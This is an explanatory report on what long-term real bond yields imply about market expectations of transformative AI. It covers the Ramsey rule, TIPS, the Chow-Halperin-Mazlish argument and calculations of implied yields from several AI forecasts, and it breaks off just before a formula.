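# Inferring AI timelines from bond yields: what interest rates can and cannot reveal

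## Real yields and what determines them

Long-term real interest rates, the returns that lenders earn after inflation, offer a way to estimate how soon investors expect artificial intelligence to transform the world. Economic theory links these rates to expected growth and to the risk of death. People who expect to be much richer later, or who doubt they will be alive, have less reason to save, and when savings are scarce borrowers must pay more for them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either investors thought advanced AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. Their November 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, developed the theory in more detail and added new statistical evidence.

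### Bond prices and yields

The simplest kind of bond is a zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment on a fixed date. Suppose a government promises to pay $100 in 30 years, and an investor buys that promise today for $55.21. The bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it to the end. Here the yield is 2%, because $55.21 growing by 2% a year becomes $100 in 30 years. If investors will pay only $41.20 for the same promise, the yield is 3%. Price and yield therefore move in opposite directions. This rise of one percentage point in the yield lowers the bond's price by about a quarter, while the same rise would lower the price of a one-year bond by about 1%.

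Researchers mostly do this calculation with continuously compounded interest. Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright (2008), in *The TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, write the yield as y = −ln(P)/n, where P is today's price of one dollar paid in n years. For the bond above, that gives −ln(0.5521)/30, or 1.98%. This is two basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) below 2%, and the gap widens at higher rates. Most Treasury bonds also pay interest, called a coupon, every six months. Gürkaynak and colleagues treat such a bond as a bundle of zero-coupon bonds, one for each payment, and use the prices of these bundles to estimate a smooth curve of zero-coupon yields.

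A long-term bond's yield is an average over the bond's life. If a 10-year zero-coupon bond yields 2% and a 20-year one yields 3%, the yield for the second decade, called a forward rate, is 4%, because 2% and 4% average to 3%. In the simplest models, investors who expected an economic upheaval between 11 and 20 years from now would push up this forward rate, and with it the 20-year yield, but leave the 10-year yield about where it was.

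An ordinary Treasury bond pays fixed dollar amounts, so its yield is nominal. If it yields 5% while prices rise by 2% a year, the holder's purchasing power grows by about 3% a year, which is the real yield. The theory concerns real yields because people save in order to buy things later. Nobody knows future inflation on the day of purchase, so the real yield has to be estimated from a forecast, and an error of one percentage point in the forecast puts the estimate off by one point. Forecasts can differ by that much. In September 2023, as Chow and colleagues point out, a simple projection from past US inflation gave 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

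Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, which the United States first issued in 1997, largely avoid this problem. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal, which is the sum that earns interest and is repaid at maturity, rises and falls with consumer prices. If prices rise by 80% over the life of a bond with $1,000 of principal, the Treasury repays $1,800. The bond pays a fixed interest rate on the adjusted principal, so the interest payments rise and fall with prices too. If prices fall over the life of the bond, the holder still gets the original $1,000 back. The adjustment runs about two and a half months behind actual prices, which makes yields erratic on TIPS close to maturity but hardly matters for long ones.

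According to the Federal Reserve's *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*, people often treat TIPS yields as real yields because the bonds carry no risk in real terms. This is true for an investor who holds them to maturity, but one who sells early gets the market price that day. The gap between the nominal yield and the TIPS yield at the same maturity is breakeven inflation, the inflation rate at which both bonds would earn the same. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, put the 10-year nominal yield at 4.92% and the 10-year TIPS yield at 2.78% in late November 2026, which implies breakeven inflation of a little over 2%. It put the 30-year real yield at 3.19%.

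Real yields exist only for some maturities. The U.S. Treasury sells TIPS with terms of 5, 10 and 30 years, and its *Daily Treasury Real Yield Curve Rates* covers 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years. The zero-coupon curve that Federal Reserve staff fit by the method of Gürkaynak and colleagues runs only from 2 to 20 years, so researchers who use it lose the last decade of maturities. Britain has sold longer bonds. Chow and colleagues note that it issued a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. Money compounding at that rate for 50 years keeps only about 30% of its purchasing power. Because U.S. real yields stop at 30 years, American bonds provide no direct evidence about what investors expect after the mid-2050s.

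### Why expected growth raises real rates

Marginal utility is the value to a person of one more unit of consumption. It falls as the person gets richer, so an extra $100 means more to someone living on $20,000 a year than to someone living on $200,000. Suppose a household earns $50,000 this year, expects to earn $100,000 next year, and spends all it earns. If its marginal utility halves whenever its consumption doubles, a dollar next year will be worth half as much to it as a dollar now. If it can borrow at no interest, it does best to borrow $25,000 and spend $75,000 in each year, which economists call consumption smoothing. It would want to borrow at least a little at any interest rate below 100%. At 100%, each extra dollar spent this year would cost two dollars next year, which are together worth the same to the household as one dollar now.

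Suppose every household expects its income to double by next year. All of them would like to borrow and nobody wants to lend, but they cannot collectively spend next year's output before it is produced. The interest rate therefore rises until people are content to consume what exists today, reaching 100% in this example. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares the effect to the market for apples: a smaller supply of savings raises the interest rate, just as a smaller supply of apples raises the price of apples. He adds that borrowers can also raise the rate, since firms that expect high returns will compete for savings to build data centers.

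The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, condenses this reasoning into one line:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, both over the same period. Impatience, ρ (rho), is how much less people value a unit of well-being for each year they must wait for it. It includes the chance of dying within the year, because people who don't care about heirs gain nothing from savings they don't live to spend. θ (theta) measures how strongly people smooth consumption. When consumption rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by about θ percent. The household above had θ = 1. With θ = 2, doubling its consumption would have cut its marginal utility to a quarter, and it would have been willing to pay far more to borrow.

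The rule follows from a comparison at the margin. A person who saves one more unit gives up its marginal utility today. Next year the person gets back 1 + r units, each worth less, by a factor that reflects ρ for the wait and by a further factor that reflects θg for being richer. If the gain exceeded the loss, the person would save more, and if it fell short, less. In equilibrium the two are equal, and for modest rates this means that r must make up for ρ and θg together. (With continuous compounding the equality is exact.)

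With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. Chow and colleagues use this as their ordinary case. With growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI, the real rate is 31%. In their paper, they instead use 1% for ordinary growth per person and get a real rate of 2%, which they describe as close to the level in advanced economies.

The real rate depends heavily on θ, and economists disagree about its value. Chow and colleagues describe a usual range that, converted to θ, runs from 0.5 to 5. With ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, the real rate would be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Real rates in their data never rose above 5%, so a high θ can fit the data only if something else holds rates down.

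The simple form of the rule assumes that everyone knows future growth. When people are uncertain about it, they save a little extra in case things go badly, and this precautionary saving lowers the rate. The effect is usually small. If yearly growth varies by about two percentage points around its average, the rate falls by two basis points when θ is 1 and by half a percentage point when θ is 5.

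The letter σ (sigma) has two opposite meanings in the literature, so it helps to check which one each work uses. In their post, Chow and colleagues write the rule as r = ρ + σg, where σ is the same as θ. In their paper, they write it as r = ρ + g/σ, where σ is 1/θ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to let consumption vary from year to year. The two formulas agree when σ = 1, so the switch is easy to miss. When σ = 2, growth of 2% adds four percentage points to the real rate under the post's formula and one under the paper's.

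### What else moves real yields

Central banks have the most influence on real rates over a few years. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so when a central bank raises its policy rate, real rates rise too, people put off spending, and growth slows. High real rates therefore go with weak growth in the short run. But Chow and colleagues expect high growth to cause high real rates in the long run, so they work with yields of ten years or more. The natural rate of interest is the level to which real short-term rates return once short-run disturbances have faded.

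Long yields also contain a term premium, which PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* describes as compensation for locking in a fixed payment instead of repeatedly buying short-dated bonds. A 30-year yield can rise because investors want more of this compensation, even if their growth expectations haven't changed. Larger government deficits increase the demand for savings, and buyers may want a higher yield to take the extra bonds. An ageing population probably lowers yields while people save more for longer retirements, though retirees who spend their savings offset some of this. Strong demand for safe assets raises the price of Treasury bonds and so lowers their yields.

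TIPS were hard to trade in their early years, so investors wanted extra yield to hold them. Gürkaynak and colleagues estimate that this premium was large in 1999 and had faded by 2003. Part of the fall in TIPS yields over those years therefore came from the bonds becoming easier to trade.

The data do not show how much each of these influences contributes to long real yields, and together they can easily move those yields by a percentage point or more. Chow and colleagues argue that growth of 30% a year would have a far larger effect. Milder changes are much harder to distinguish from these other influences. Halperin conceded in the Mercatus Center interview that an expected rise in growth from the present 2% or 3% to 5% would be astounding, but still hard to detect in interest rates.

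### Transformative AI and timelines

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a funder and writer on AI risk, who in 2016 defined it informally as AI with at least as profound an effect as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Calculations need a more exact definition, so Chow and colleagues split the idea into two cases. They define aligned transformative AI as AI that causes world GDP to grow by more than 30% a year, a threshold they take from the researcher Tom Davidson, and unaligned transformative AI as AI that causes human extinction. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

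These definitions are narrow. They exclude AI that doubled the growth rate from 2% to 4%, which would be among the largest economic events of the past century. They also exclude AI that left people alive but without control over their future, an outcome many researchers would also call unaligned. So even if investors were found to give transformative AI, in this sense, little probability, they could still expect a great deal from AI.

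In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates. It assigns a chance to each year or span of years, and usually some chance to "much later or never". People often shorten a timeline to its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. In 2020, for example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a well-known forecast by estimating when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. Chow and colleagues report that its median was 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance of no arrival by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

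A bond's price depends on how a forecast distributes probability across the years before the bond matures, not just on the forecast's median. Two forecasters who share a median of 2050 should disagree about the right yield on a 10-year bond if one gives a 10% chance to the next decade and the other almost none. Probability that falls after the bond matures does not affect its price. A 30-year bond bought in 2020 matures in 2050, so half of the probability in Cotra's original forecast lay beyond the life of the longest real bond that the US Treasury sells.

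## The argument from low real yields to late AI

Chow and colleagues published their argument on 10 January 2023 as *AGI and the EMH*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above human level on all tasks. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so that nobody can use it to beat the market reliably. The argument has four premises:

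1. Transformative AI would bring either explosive growth or human extinction.
2. If investors expected either of these, people would save less, and long-term real interest rates would be high.
3. Long-term real rates are not very high.
4. Bond prices reflect well-informed beliefs about the future.

The first three premises imply that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. Investors could be wrong, so this alone gives nobody else a reason to expect late AI. The fourth premise provides a reason, because if bond prices sum up what well-informed people believe, someone who expects early AI should become less confident.

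Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were decisively rejecting arrival within ten years and, more cautiously, that markets did not seem to put particularly high odds on arrival within 30 to 50 years. They also asked whether readers should revise their own forecasts, and answered "Probably!" They considered the argument the best "outside view" evidence on timelines, meaning evidence that does not depend on a detailed model of how AI will develop. They recommended weighing it alongside such models.

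Chow and colleagues have revised the work several times. In the post, they claimed that growth and extinction risk would both raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model". In their November 2023 paper, which they marked as preliminary, they left out the post's trading advice, added survey forecasts from 89 countries, and described some models in which expected growth leaves rates unchanged. They revised the paper in December 2024 under the title *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and released another version in June 2026. The newest version, which Andrews and Farboodi (2026) summarise in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, keeps the central claim about growth and extinction, and its appendix covers models in which faster expected growth goes with flat or falling real yields.

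### Growth and survival in the Euler equation

The Ramsey rule is a simplified form of the Euler equation, which describes a person who cannot gain by saving one unit more or one unit less. For a choice between this year and next, it reads:

1 = β × s × E[u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)] × (1 + r)

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and u′ is marginal utility, so the fraction compares the value of an extra unit next year with its value now. E is the average over everything that might happen. β measures patience, and s is the chance of surviving the year. Together β and s make up the ρ of the Ramsey rule. (Chow and colleagues write s as δ and call it the probability of death, but the equation works only if it is the probability of survival.)

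To see the effect of growth alone, suppose that survival is certain and everyone knows consumption will rise by 30% next year. With θ = 1, an extra unit of consumption next year is worth 1/1.30, or 77%, of what it is worth now. Savings must grow by 30% to make up for this, and by a little more to make up for impatience. With β = 0.99, 1 + r is 1.30/0.99, so the real rate is 31%, the same as under the Ramsey rule. The rate is sensitive to θ, at about 15% when θ is 0.5 and 71% when θ is 2. Even 15% is three times the highest real rate in the data that Chow and colleagues collected.

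Extinction risk enters the equation through s. In the post, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, the expected repayment is only $5, because half the time nobody is left to repay. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the debt is $20 and the expected repayment is $10. In the equation, s = 0.5 makes 1 + r equal to 2. The extinction case is simpler than the growth case because survivors are no richer than before, so the answer doesn't depend on θ, whose value economists dispute.

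Smaller risks also have large effects. A 10% chance of extinction within the year, combined with ordinary growth of 2%, gives a real rate of about 14%. A 21.5% chance gives 31%, the same as certain survival with growth of 30%. Because both prospects raise the rate, the argument doesn't depend on whether AI will be aligned. For the same reason, an observer who saw only a rise in yields could not tell whether investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction.

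Over longer periods, the real yield depends on how consumption when the bond matures compares with consumption today. Suppose everyone knows that growth will stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 30%. With θ = 1, the 20-year real yield remains at 3%, but the 30-year yield rises to almost 12% because consumption in year 30 is about 20 times today's. Steady growth of 10.6% a year would lead to the same consumption in year 30, and so to the same 30-year yield. Chow and colleagues therefore say their argument works whether AI speeds up growth suddenly or gradually, as long as people become rich before the bond matures.

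These calculations use Chow and colleagues' simplifying assumption that the path of consumption is given. In a real economy, people who expected to be rich could invest less and consume more now. Consumption would then grow less before the bond matures, and the yield would rise less. Investors are also unsure when, or whether, AI will arrive, so the yield implied by a forecast is far below the yield calculated as if its arrival were certain.

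### How low the rates were

The US 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, just before the post appeared. It had averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero as recently as March. An Austrian 100-year bond yielded less than 3% in nominal terms, so buyers who expected any inflation were accepting a lower real return.

Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. By late November it was 3.19%. That is "not very high" in the sense that it is far below the rates that would go with a confident expectation of explosive growth within a decade or two. It is harder to say whether the prospect of transformative AI has raised the yield at all, because nobody can observe what it would be if investors gave transformative AI no probability.

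### Other models of saving

The Euler equation above describes a single household that represents the whole population and plans for the indefinite future. Overlapping-generations models replace it with successive generations who save while young and spend while old. In Chow and colleagues' simple version, each person lives for two periods and θ is 1. The real rate then equals ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. This term changes the level of the rate, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by one point, and a higher risk of death still raises it.

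A similar result holds in a benchmark model by the economist Iván Werning, in which people face risks to their own incomes that they cannot insure against. They save more as a precaution, which lowers the real rate at every level of growth but does not change how much the rate rises with growth. This assumes that personal income risk does not vary with the state of the economy. AI that made some people rich while others lost their jobs would probably violate that assumption.

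In the standard model, θ measures both how much people dislike consumption that varies from year to year and how much they dislike gambles. Recursive preferences use a separate number for each attitude, since someone might refuse risky bets but be content to live modestly now and richly later. Chow and colleagues cite work by Joel Flynn, Lawrence Schmidt and Alexis Akira Toda showing that the response of real rates to growth still depends on how much people dislike variation in consumption over time. Extinction risk has the same effect as in the standard model.

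All of these models require growth to lower marginal utility. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or if new products keep extra money just as valuable, they can expect rapid growth and still want to save. The prospect of extinction would raise real rates even in these cases.

### Why bonds rather than shares

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it futile to infer expectations about AI from shares in chip makers and AI developers. Their main reason is that extinction would make shares worthless, while growth might make them more valuable. Two investors who both expect AI within ten years could therefore disagree about whether to buy shares, if one expects abundance and the other extinction, but both would have a reason to avoid long-term bonds at today's yields.

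Faster growth can raise or lower share prices, even if nobody fears extinction. A share is a claim on future profits, priced by discounting them at the going interest rate. Faster growth raises both the profits and the rate. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy forever, the share price is the coming year's dividend divided by r − g. By the Ramsey rule, r − g equals ρ + (θ − 1)g. Suppose ρ is 3% and permanent growth doubles from 2% to 4%. When θ is 2, the share price falls from 20 times the dividend to about 14 times. When θ is 1, it stays at about 33 times because the two effects cancel. When θ is 0.5, it rises from 50 times to 100 times.

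Higher growth thus lowers share prices relative to dividends when θ is above 1. Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, both in the appendix and in the November 2023 paper, where they write that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1/θ) must be greater than one. Their example fits the correct condition. They cite an elasticity estimate of 0.1, which makes θ equal to 10, and say share prices would then fall strongly on news of faster growth. The slip does not affect their main point, since economists disagree about whether θ is above or below 1.

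Stock-market investors might also not receive all the profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and other developers might promise to give away profits above some level. A government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI. The company might not be listed on a stock exchange, in which case no share index would directly include its gains.

Andrews and Farboodi give a more general reason for using bonds. Financial economists value any asset with a stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in each possible future state. A safe bond pays the same amount in every state, so its price depends only on this factor. A share's price also depends on how much the company will pay out, and an investor cannot separate the effect of the discount factor from that of expected payouts by looking at the price alone.

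One reader commented on the appendix by Chow and colleagues that the right signal is the price of semiconductor shares relative to other shares. A higher discount rate affects both groups, so the comparison removes much of its effect. Most large chip makers are also listed, and private rivals would find them hard to displace. The reader noted that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year.

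The reply holds for profits, but a result in Andrews and Farboodi's paper implies that the comparison also removes the signal about extinction. For two assets that pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about the futures in which payments still have value. A greater risk of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. Chip shares may well be the more sensitive measure of the profits investors expect from AI, but they cannot replace bonds as a measure of both forms of transformative AI.

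Land and raw materials have similar drawbacks. They could become very valuable if AI replaced human labour but still needed space and minerals, though that depends on how future production works. Higher interest rates and the prospect of extinction would both lower their prices.

### If markets are wrong

Someone confident that transformative AI is near can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Chow and colleagues offered this as the alternative to late timelines and noted that it has practical consequences. If real rates are too low, an investor can bet that they will rise, for example by short-selling long-term government bonds (borrowing bonds and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply).

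By one estimate, $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasury bonds alone. Investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, whose average price would fall by roughly 4% for each percentage point that yields rose. Chow and colleagues had calculated that a well-known AI forecast implied a 30-year real rate three points higher. If all yields rose by that much, the bonds would lose 12% of their value, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to run, so a rise in long-term yields alone would cost their holders about $1 trillion.

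They also suggested borrowing at current rates and spending the money now, for instance on AI safety research. Unlike the bet on bonds, this can pay off even if bond prices do not adjust before AI arrives. A person who expects to be dead or very rich in 15 years gains from a cheap 30-year loan either way. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that the bet on bonds is risky. Rates could fall before they rose, which would raise bond prices and might force the investor to buy the borrowed bonds back at a loss. An unaligned AI could also cause extinction before bond prices had adjusted.

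### Which premises are disputed

The premise that transformative AI brings explosive growth or extinction is true by Chow and colleagues' definition of the term. The dispute is over whether very capable AI would be transformative in this sense. They cite a 2023 survey of European economists on how AI would affect global growth over the next decade. Of those who answered, 64% expected it to raise growth to between 4% and 6% a year, and the other 36% expected no change. Investors who share these views could expect human-level AI soon and still be willing to hold bonds at low yields.

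Economists have mostly attacked the premise that expected growth raises real rates. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that rates would rise substantially before AI arrived if control of AI labour went to those who were already wealthy. In a newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe real rate falls to nearly zero. Economists have criticised the premise about extinction risk less, though some readers of the original post doubted that people who feared the end of the world would borrow and spend.

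Few people dispute the yield data, but yields have risen since 2022, so the premise that rates are low is weaker than when the post appeared. Most of the debate in the post's comments was about whether bond prices reflect well-informed beliefs. One commenter argued that traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind, so prices cannot reflect one. Another replied that traders have a strong incentive to look for important probabilities they have been ignoring.

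## The yield that a given AI forecast implies

To judge from real yields whether investors expect early transformative AI, we need to know how high yields would be if they did. In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues calculated this for a 30-year real bond, using Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast. Their model gave a yield of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI had no chance of arriving. The calculation uses the Euler equation but averages over every year in which AI might arrive instead of assuming a known date.

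### The inputs

A yearly arrival probability is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Chow and colleagues smoothed Cotra's forecast into three steps: 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year from 2031 to 2036, and 4% a year from 2037 to 2052. Eight years at 2% do not add up to 16%, because each year's chance applies only to futures in which AI has not yet arrived. The chance of getting through all eight years without an arrival is 0.98⁸, or 85%. For the full 30 years it is

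0.98⁸ × 0.97⁶ × 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.37

so these inputs give a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2052. The smoothing puts the median in 2045, five years later than Cotra's own. This matters little for a 30-year bond, whose price depends mainly on the total chance of arrival before it matures.

In this calculation, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until AI arrives. If AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned and humanity dies out, a figure that Chow and colleagues took from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. If humanity survives, growth jumps to 30% a year and stays there. Impatience (ρ) is 1% a year, and θ is 1.

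### Pricing the bond

The price of a safe bond is the average value of its payment across all possible futures. Each future counts in proportion to its probability and to the marginal utility of the people living in it. For a bond that pays one unit of consumption after n years, this gives

P = e^(−ρn) × E[S × (C₀/Cₙ)^θ]

C and E mean the same as in the Euler equation, and S is 1 if people are still alive in year n and 0 if not.

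Take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, at the end of 2052. If AI has not arrived by then, 30 years of growth at 1.8% will have made people 1.71 times as rich as today. With θ = 1, this reduces the value of the payment to $100/1.71, or about $58.60, and 30 years of impatience reduce it further to $43.40. If AI had no chance of arriving, the bond would cost $43.40 and yield 2.8%.

If aligned AI arrives in 2040, seventeen years of growth at 1.8% and thirteen at 30% make people 41 times as rich by the end of 2052, so the $100 is worth $1.81 today. The chance of an aligned arrival in that year is 2.1%, so this possibility adds about four cents to the price of the bond, while futures that end in extinction add nothing.

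Adding up all the arrival years gives a price of about $18.40. The futures without AI contribute $16.00, which is 37% of $43.40. The aligned arrivals contribute about $2.40, although they have 54% of the probability. A price of $18.40 corresponds to a yield of 5.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points below the figure that Chow and colleagues report. The difference probably comes from timing details, such as whether rapid growth starts in the year of arrival or the year after.

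Putting average growth into the Ramsey rule gives a misleading answer. Averaged over these futures, yearly growth is about seven percentage points higher than it would be without AI, which suggests a yield seven points higher. The model's yield is only three points higher because the model averages the value of the payment rather than the growth rate. A bondholder in a future without AI is relatively poor and values the payment highly, so that future has a large weight in the price.

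Even without AI, the model predicts a yield of 2.8%, well above the actual 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Economists have long known that simple models of saving predict rates that are too high. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the simplicity of their model and note that adding precautionary saving would lower the predicted yields. They therefore emphasise the difference of about three percentage points between the yields with and without AI. This is reasonable if whatever the model omits lowers both yields equally. If the prospect of AI also made people save more as a precaution, the difference would be smaller, as it is when Chow and colleagues add a chance that growth stops altogether.

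### A shortcut

A simple formula reproduces most of the model's results because a payment made some time after AI arrives is worth very little. After five years of growth at 30%, the payment is worth 29% of what it would be worth without AI, after ten years 9%, and after twenty less than 1%. If AI causes extinction, the payment is worthless immediately.

Suppose, then, that payments after arrival are worth nothing at all. The bond has value only if AI does not arrive before it matures. Call the chance of this N. The price is then N times the price without AI. Because the yield is −ln(P)/n, multiplying the price by N adds −ln(N)/n to the yield:

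extra yield ≈ −ln(N)/n

For Cotra's forecast, the shortcut gives −ln(0.37)/30, or 3.3 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi use the same idea in a more general model, which allows for a date after which asset prices no longer matter to anyone. This could be because humanity is extinct or because people have everything they want. More consumption would then be worth nothing, so the stochastic discount factor is zero. The shortcut treats the arrival of transformative AI as such a date.

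The extra yield is also close to the average yearly arrival probability over the bond's life. In Cotra's forecast this average is 3.27%, almost the same as the shortcut's 3.3 points. A 3% yearly chance that money will soon lose nearly all its value affects the decision to save much as a 3% yearly chance of death would.

Chow and colleagues also tried other timelines. For two of them, they scaled Cotra's probabilities down to give a 20% or a 10% chance of arrival by 2043, the FTX Future Fund's median estimate and "lower threshold". For two very short timelines, they assumed a 50% chance within five or ten years and the same yearly probability afterwards.

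| Forecast | Chance of no arrival in 30 years | Extra yield by the shortcut | Extra yield in Chow and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | about 85% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | about 70% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast, smoothed | 37% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% within ten years | 12.5% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 1.6% | 13.9 points | 13.0 points |

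The two shortest timelines imply yields of about 9% and 16%, far above anything in the data that Chow and colleagues collected, which is why they claim that markets were decisively rejecting arrival within ten years. The two longest timelines add about a percentage point or less to the implied yield, which is no larger than the effect of ordinary influences.

The shortcut's estimates are slightly too high because payments soon after aligned AI arrives still have some value. If it arrives a year or two before the bond matures, people have had little time to get rich. The error is somewhat larger than it appears in the table, because the shortcut uses continuous compounding and the published figures appear to use yearly compounding, which makes high rates look higher. With continuous compounding throughout, the full sum for Cotra's forecast is 2.9 points, while the shortcut gives 3.3. For the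 five-year timeline, the full sum is between 11 and 12 points, while the shortcut gives 13.9.

The same reasoning explains why the risk of misalignment hardly affects the yield. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100%, the yield rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Extinction and explosive growth both make later payments nearly worthless. They differ only in how much they reduce the value of payments in the first few years after AI arrives. The shortcut is exact if all AI is unaligned.

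Economists disagree about θ, but its value matters much less here than when everyone knows that growth will be 30%. With Cotra's probabilities, the extra yield is 2.4 points when θ is 0.5 and 3.1 points when θ is 2. The extra yield cannot exceed 3.3 points however high θ is, because the bond keeps its full value in the 37% of futures without AI. The choice of θ matters less only if AI brings growth of around 30%.

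The shortcut is less accurate for shorter bonds. Under Cotra's forecast, it adds 2.2 percentage points to a 10-year yield, while the full sum adds only 1.5. In most cases where aligned AI arrives within ten years, only a few years of rapid growth occur before the bond matures, so the bond's payment keeps more of its value.

### A forecast from 2026

The 2022 inputs, now outdated, included a 2% chance that transformative AI would arrive in 2026. In predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 5% chance that some AI system would outperform the world's leading expert in any field by the end of the year, and a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated. These events differ from 30% growth or extinction, so the new percentages cannot simply replace the old ones.

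Most forecasters predict when an AI capability will arrive, not how it will affect the economy. The AI Futures Project, for example, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will appear, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To infer a yield from such a forecast, one must also make assumptions about how the AI will affect economic growth and human survival.

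Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes figures for both steps. In 2026 about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of 8 November 2030 for the announcement of the first general AI system. They put the chance of this at 25% by 26 March 2028 and 75% by October 2036. The yields below are this report's own calculations, not Metaculus's or Chow and colleagues'. They are for a 30-year real bond bought at the end of November 2026, with ρ and θ set as in the 2023 model.

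Suppose first that general AI would be transformative in the model's sense, bringing growth of 30% or extinction. The published percentiles end in 2036, twenty years before the bond matures, so the remaining 25% of the probability requires an assumption. If AI never arrives in those futures, N is 0.25 and the extra yield is −ln(0.25)/30, or 4.6 points. If AI instead keeps arriving at the forecast's implied rate for 2030 to 2036, about 11% a year, N falls to about 0.02 and the full sum gives an extra yield of nearly 11 points. Even the lower figure, added to the model's 2.8%, gives a real yield of more than 7%.

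Metaculus forecasters expect milder effects, at least at first. For the five years after artificial general intelligence arrives, their median forecast is world growth of 7.41% a year, with the middle half of forecasts between 3.38% and 11.6%, and they give human extinction a 1% chance. The growth forecast comes from only 35 people. If growth rises to 7.4% as soon as general AI arrives and stays there until the bond matures, the shortcut no longer works, because after 25 years of this growth a payment still has about a quarter of the value it would have without AI. The full sum then gives an extra yield of 2.8 to 3.8 points, depending on the same assumption about the remaining 25%. With growth of 3.4%, the bottom of the middle half, the extra yield is only about one point.

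| Assumed effect of general AI | Extra 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| Growth of 30% a year, or extinction | 4.6 to 10.7 points |
| Growth of 7.4% a year, 1% chance of extinction | 2.8 to 3.8 points |
| Growth of 3.4% a year, 1% chance of extinction | 1.0 to 1.2 points |

The assumed effect on growth thus matters more than the missing tail of the forecast, and forecasts of that effect are much less certain. Growth might also take years to speed up after general AI arrives. A five-year delay would reduce the 2.8 points in the middle row to 2.4.

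Other questions on the platform are directly about the economic effect, though the available answers are from 2025. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) is about the first year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, which is close to Chow and colleagues' definition of aligned transformative AI. The median answer was January 2055. A 30-year bond bought in 2025 matures at about that date, so N is roughly 0.5 and the shortcut gives an extra yield of 2.3 points. Another forecast, for "transformative AI", had a median of May 2042 and a 75% chance of arrival by January 2069. Interpolating between those dates gives an N of about 0.36 and an extra yield of 3.4 points, almost the same as Cotra's forecast gave in 2022.

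These answers can be combined with the 2026 forecast as a rough check. The 174 people who answered Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of growth of at least 30% in one or more of the following 15 years. If this also holds for the general AI system in the 2026 forecast, a 75% chance of arrival by October 2036 implies at least a 43% chance of such growth by October 2051. N is then at most 0.57, and the shortcut gives about 1.9 points. (A single year of 30% growth would have a smaller effect than the model's permanent acceleration, so this figure is probably too high.)

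The model's real yield without AI is 2.8%, so adding two to three percentage points gives roughly 5% to 6%. The actual 30-year real yield was 3.19% in late November 2026.

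## The probability that a given yield implies

The shortcut that turns a forecast into a yield, extra yield ≈ −ln(N)/n, also works in reverse. The extra yield is the actual yield minus the baseline yield, which is the yield that would hold if investors gave transformative AI no probability. Solving for N, the chance that AI does not arrive before the bond matures, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of arrival within T years:

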